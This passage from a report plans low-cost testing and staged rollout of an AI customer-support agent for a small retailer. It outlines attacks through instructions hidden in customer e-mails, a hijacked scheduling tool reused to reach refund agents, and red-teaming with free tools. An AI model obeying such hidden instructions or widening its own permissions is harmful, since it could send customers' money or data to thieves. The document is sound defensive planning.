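The agencies use an invented support agent to show how limits can fail. The organisation connects a third-party scheduling tool, grants it broad access when the system starts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. To avoid this, the retailer's payment program should check every request separately. The agencies also recommend that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that the agent be unable to change its own permissions.

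### Cheap evidence before launch

The provider's system card is free, and the retailer mainly needs the part about instructions hidden in e-mails. High scores elsewhere in the card are less useful. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with strong results on public leaderboards may still fail once a firm connects it to its own data and safeguards. The contract terms are also worth an hour's reading, because they determine what the provider may do with customers' e-mails.

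Two groups of three employees can each meet for two hours to do the failure analysis, since different groups tend to find different risks. They can use a short FMEA table and rank the entries by severity.

Testing on the shop's own cases takes the most time, and Singapore has the best public record of what it involves. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, helped bring together 17 organisations that used generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms for a pilot, described in its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred cases. Thirteen of the 17 organisations had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, and they rarely used ready-made benchmarks.

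The two testing steps in the retailer's plan take 52 hours, which is at the lower end of that range, and require no specialists. The retailer picks 60 old e-mails at random, writes 40 difficult ones, and runs each three times against a simple test copy with invented orders and a dummy refund function. Even if none of the 60 ordinary cases fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 5 percent by the rule of three, or 250 conversations a month. That evidence is far too weak to justify letting the agent work alone, so the staged release has to supply more.

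The retailer could save time by borrowing from the pilot test of a customer service chatbot, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) summarises. The client supplied sample prompts on sensitive topics, the testers used ten standard methods to turn them into attacks, and a program scored the answers. Experts read only the high-risk answers with low scores. The retailer's fraud specialist could likewise write 20 false claims and use a tool to vary them.

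At a hospital in the same pilot, testers checked the intermediate steps as well as the result. They compared the facts the model had extracted from medical reports with an expert's version, then used ordinary code to work out what the guideline recommended for those facts. For the retailer, a programmer could record which order the agent looked up and the purchase date it used, and have code calculate the refund due under the returns policy. If a refund was wrong, the programmer could then tell whether the agent had misread the order or misapplied the policy.

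The AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) reports that safeguards which work in English can fail in Chinese. If some of the retailer's customers write in Turkish or Polish, some of the test e-mails should be in those languages.

The retailer can run its attacks with free tools. It needs 800probes to run 400 attacks both before and after repairs, and Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 a month, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, so a firm that rents an OpenAI model has an extra reason to judge success by its own payment log. Of the six commercial platforms in the comparison, only Enkrypt AI publishes prices. It offers a free plan, and its paid plans start at 149 dollars a month.

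Having a program invent new attacks is harder. The AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) reports that doing so took substantial design effort and computing power. The fraud specialist's eight hours may therefore be the most valuable part of this step, particularly if spent reading the agent's replies and trying again.

### The fallback and the staged release

The cheapest fallback is to have the team that answered e-mail before the agent was introduced take over again. This requires a switch that sends all messages to a shared inbox, a telephone number that works when the mail service doesn't, and a one-hour rehearsal. Some employees should keep answering a few customers every week to stay in practice. The agent should also stop and pass a case to the team whenever it is uncertain or a lookup fails, a default that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

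A shop with 170 conversations a day learns little from letting the agent serve only 5 percent of its customers. It can instead let the agent handle every conversation and add to its powers one at a time.

For the first two weeks, the agent only writes drafts, and employees correct and send them. Employees would have had to answer these customers anyway, and marking a draft as right or wrong takes about five seconds, so the retailer gets about 2,300 marked drafts for a little over three hours of extra work. If none contained a serious error, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.13 percent on the rate of such errors in similar conversations.

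This bound holds only if employees notice the errors, but people tend to approve what a machine suggests. In one of every 20 conversations, the system should therefore hide the draft until the employee has written an answer, and then show both. That gives about 115 comparisons in two weeks.

In the next two weeks, the agent answers questions about deliveries and returns on its own, and an employee reads 25 of its conversations a day. After that, it may pay refunds of up to 50 euros. The agent gets each new power only after a full week without a serious error, which means sending money to the wrong person, including another customer's data in a reply, or missing a danger. If it makes a serious error, it goes back a stage. When the provider changes the model, the agent goes back to writing drafts for a few days.

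### What a small firm can share or borrow

Twenty appliance retailers could each contribute 30 anonymised e-mails to a common test set. At ten minutes per case, each shop would spend five hours and get 600 cases. A trade association could manage the test set and keep it private, so that thieves can't study it and providers can't train on it. The shops could share the customers' messages and the facts of each order, but not the correct answers, because one shop accepts returns for 14 days and another for 60. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* reports that firms also can't simply copy filters from one system to another.

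Written guidance is easier to reuse. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) has one-page summaries of real tests, and *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* sets out a testing framework for public services that also covers AI agents.

Singapore turned its pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that 30 applications from 14 sectors had been tested by May 2026. One was a retailer's chatbot that draws its answers only from question-and-answer pairs the company has approved. This strict limit would suit many small shops.

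The sandbox matches firms with testers but does not test systems or issue certificates itself. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the foundation makes introductions for free, but the testers may charge, and the foundation was working towards paying part of their fees. Applicants must add something new to the foundation's knowledge, so it might turn away a shop with an ordinary support agent if it has already accepted several like it. IMDA, the foundation's parent agency, has a separate scheme that subsidises three-month trials for small firms that want to try ready-made tools, described in its *About artificial intelligence (AI)*.

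These programmes show that firms can test a real application in a few weeks, but not how much safer the testing makes it, because the foundation did not ask to see the pilot's test results. Many of the participants were banks, hospitals and other large organisations, which have experts that a shop doesn't.

In the EU, help for small firms is less immediate. The Digital Omnibus requires every member state to have, by August 2027, a regulatory sandbox where providers can develop and test innovative AI systems under an authority's supervision before putting them into service. A retailer that assembles its own agent might qualify as a provider, but one that buys a finished agent probably would not. The Omnibus also allows an EU-level sandbox with priority for small firms, but it covers only systems whose developer also made the underlying model and systems on very large platforms, so it would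 exclude the retailer's agent.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the Act's other relief for small firms, including simplified documentation, lighter expectations for quality management and lower caps on fines. The first two matter mainly to providers of high-risk systems. National authorities may also give small firms guidance and advice, which is more useful to the retailer because it could settle whether the retailer counts as a provider.

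CSET recommends partnering with universities for training and some independent review. Students could spend a term attacking the test copy, which should contain only invented customer records. They would bring time and fresh ideas, but somebody at the shop would have to judge their findings.

An insurer might cover losses that remain after these measures, but a fraud policy may be written for cases where a thief deceives an employee. The retailer should ask for written confirmation that the policy also covers payments made by a deceived AI agent. The insurer's questions may also be a useful checklist.

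Hosted services offer the largest saving. If a supplier spends 54,400 euros on testing a support agent and sells it to 1,000 shops, each shop's share is about 54 euros. Each shop still has to test the agent against its own returns policy and limits, because the supplier has never seen them.

### Two objections to relying on others and testing briefly

If 1,000 shops use the same hosted agent, one successful trick may work on all of them, and one outage stops them all. Building their own agents would help only partly, because many would rent the same model, and the agencies point out that an agent inherits its model's weaknesses. Separate limits for each shop help more. If the trick worked everywhere on the same day, shops with only a 200-euro cap could lose 34 million euros in total, while shops with the retailer's full limits would lose half a million, or 500 euros each, a loss they could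 survive. But no shop can remove the shared weakness by itself, so the provider has to find and repair it.

A short programme may also do harm if it makes a manager overconfident. After 15 days of work, the manager may tell customers that the agent is "fully tested" and raise the refund limit to 500 euros. A written record can make this less likely if it gives the numbers, for example "60 ordinary cases without a failure, so up to 5 percent could still fail; 400 attacks, none by a specialist; no photographs". The manager should also agree in advance what new evidence a higher limit would require. There is no good evidence that short programmes like this one prevent incidents, and the limits placed on the agent are a stronger reason to adopt the plan than the tests are.

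### When to buy help or keep the work with people

The plan hardly tests the agent against skilled attackers, who would spend days adapting to its replies. It will probably miss failures that happen once in 10,000 conversations, and it doesn't check the mail server or website for ordinary security holes. The plan also doesn't include a second provider, so replies will be slow during a long outage.

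Outside help makes sense when a limit can't keep the possible loss small. Two days of a specialist's time cost about 3,000 euros, which is a lot for a shop that can lose 500 euros a day, but reasonable before the agent gets access to every customer's address or the right to approve larger refunds. A small firm may struggle to tell a good tester from a bad one. In May, Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testers, which *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) describes as the first in Asia. Elsewhere, the retailer can ask for a sample report and check whether it lists the exact attacks and the number of attempts.

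People should do any task themselves if a mistake could injure someone or can't be undone, unless somebody reliably checks the AI system's answer in time. The retailer's agent can explain how to return a hob, but if a customer asks how to wire one in, it should give them an electrician's telephone number. Since the agent may not recognise every dangerous question, the shop should also put an emergency number at the top of every automatic reply.
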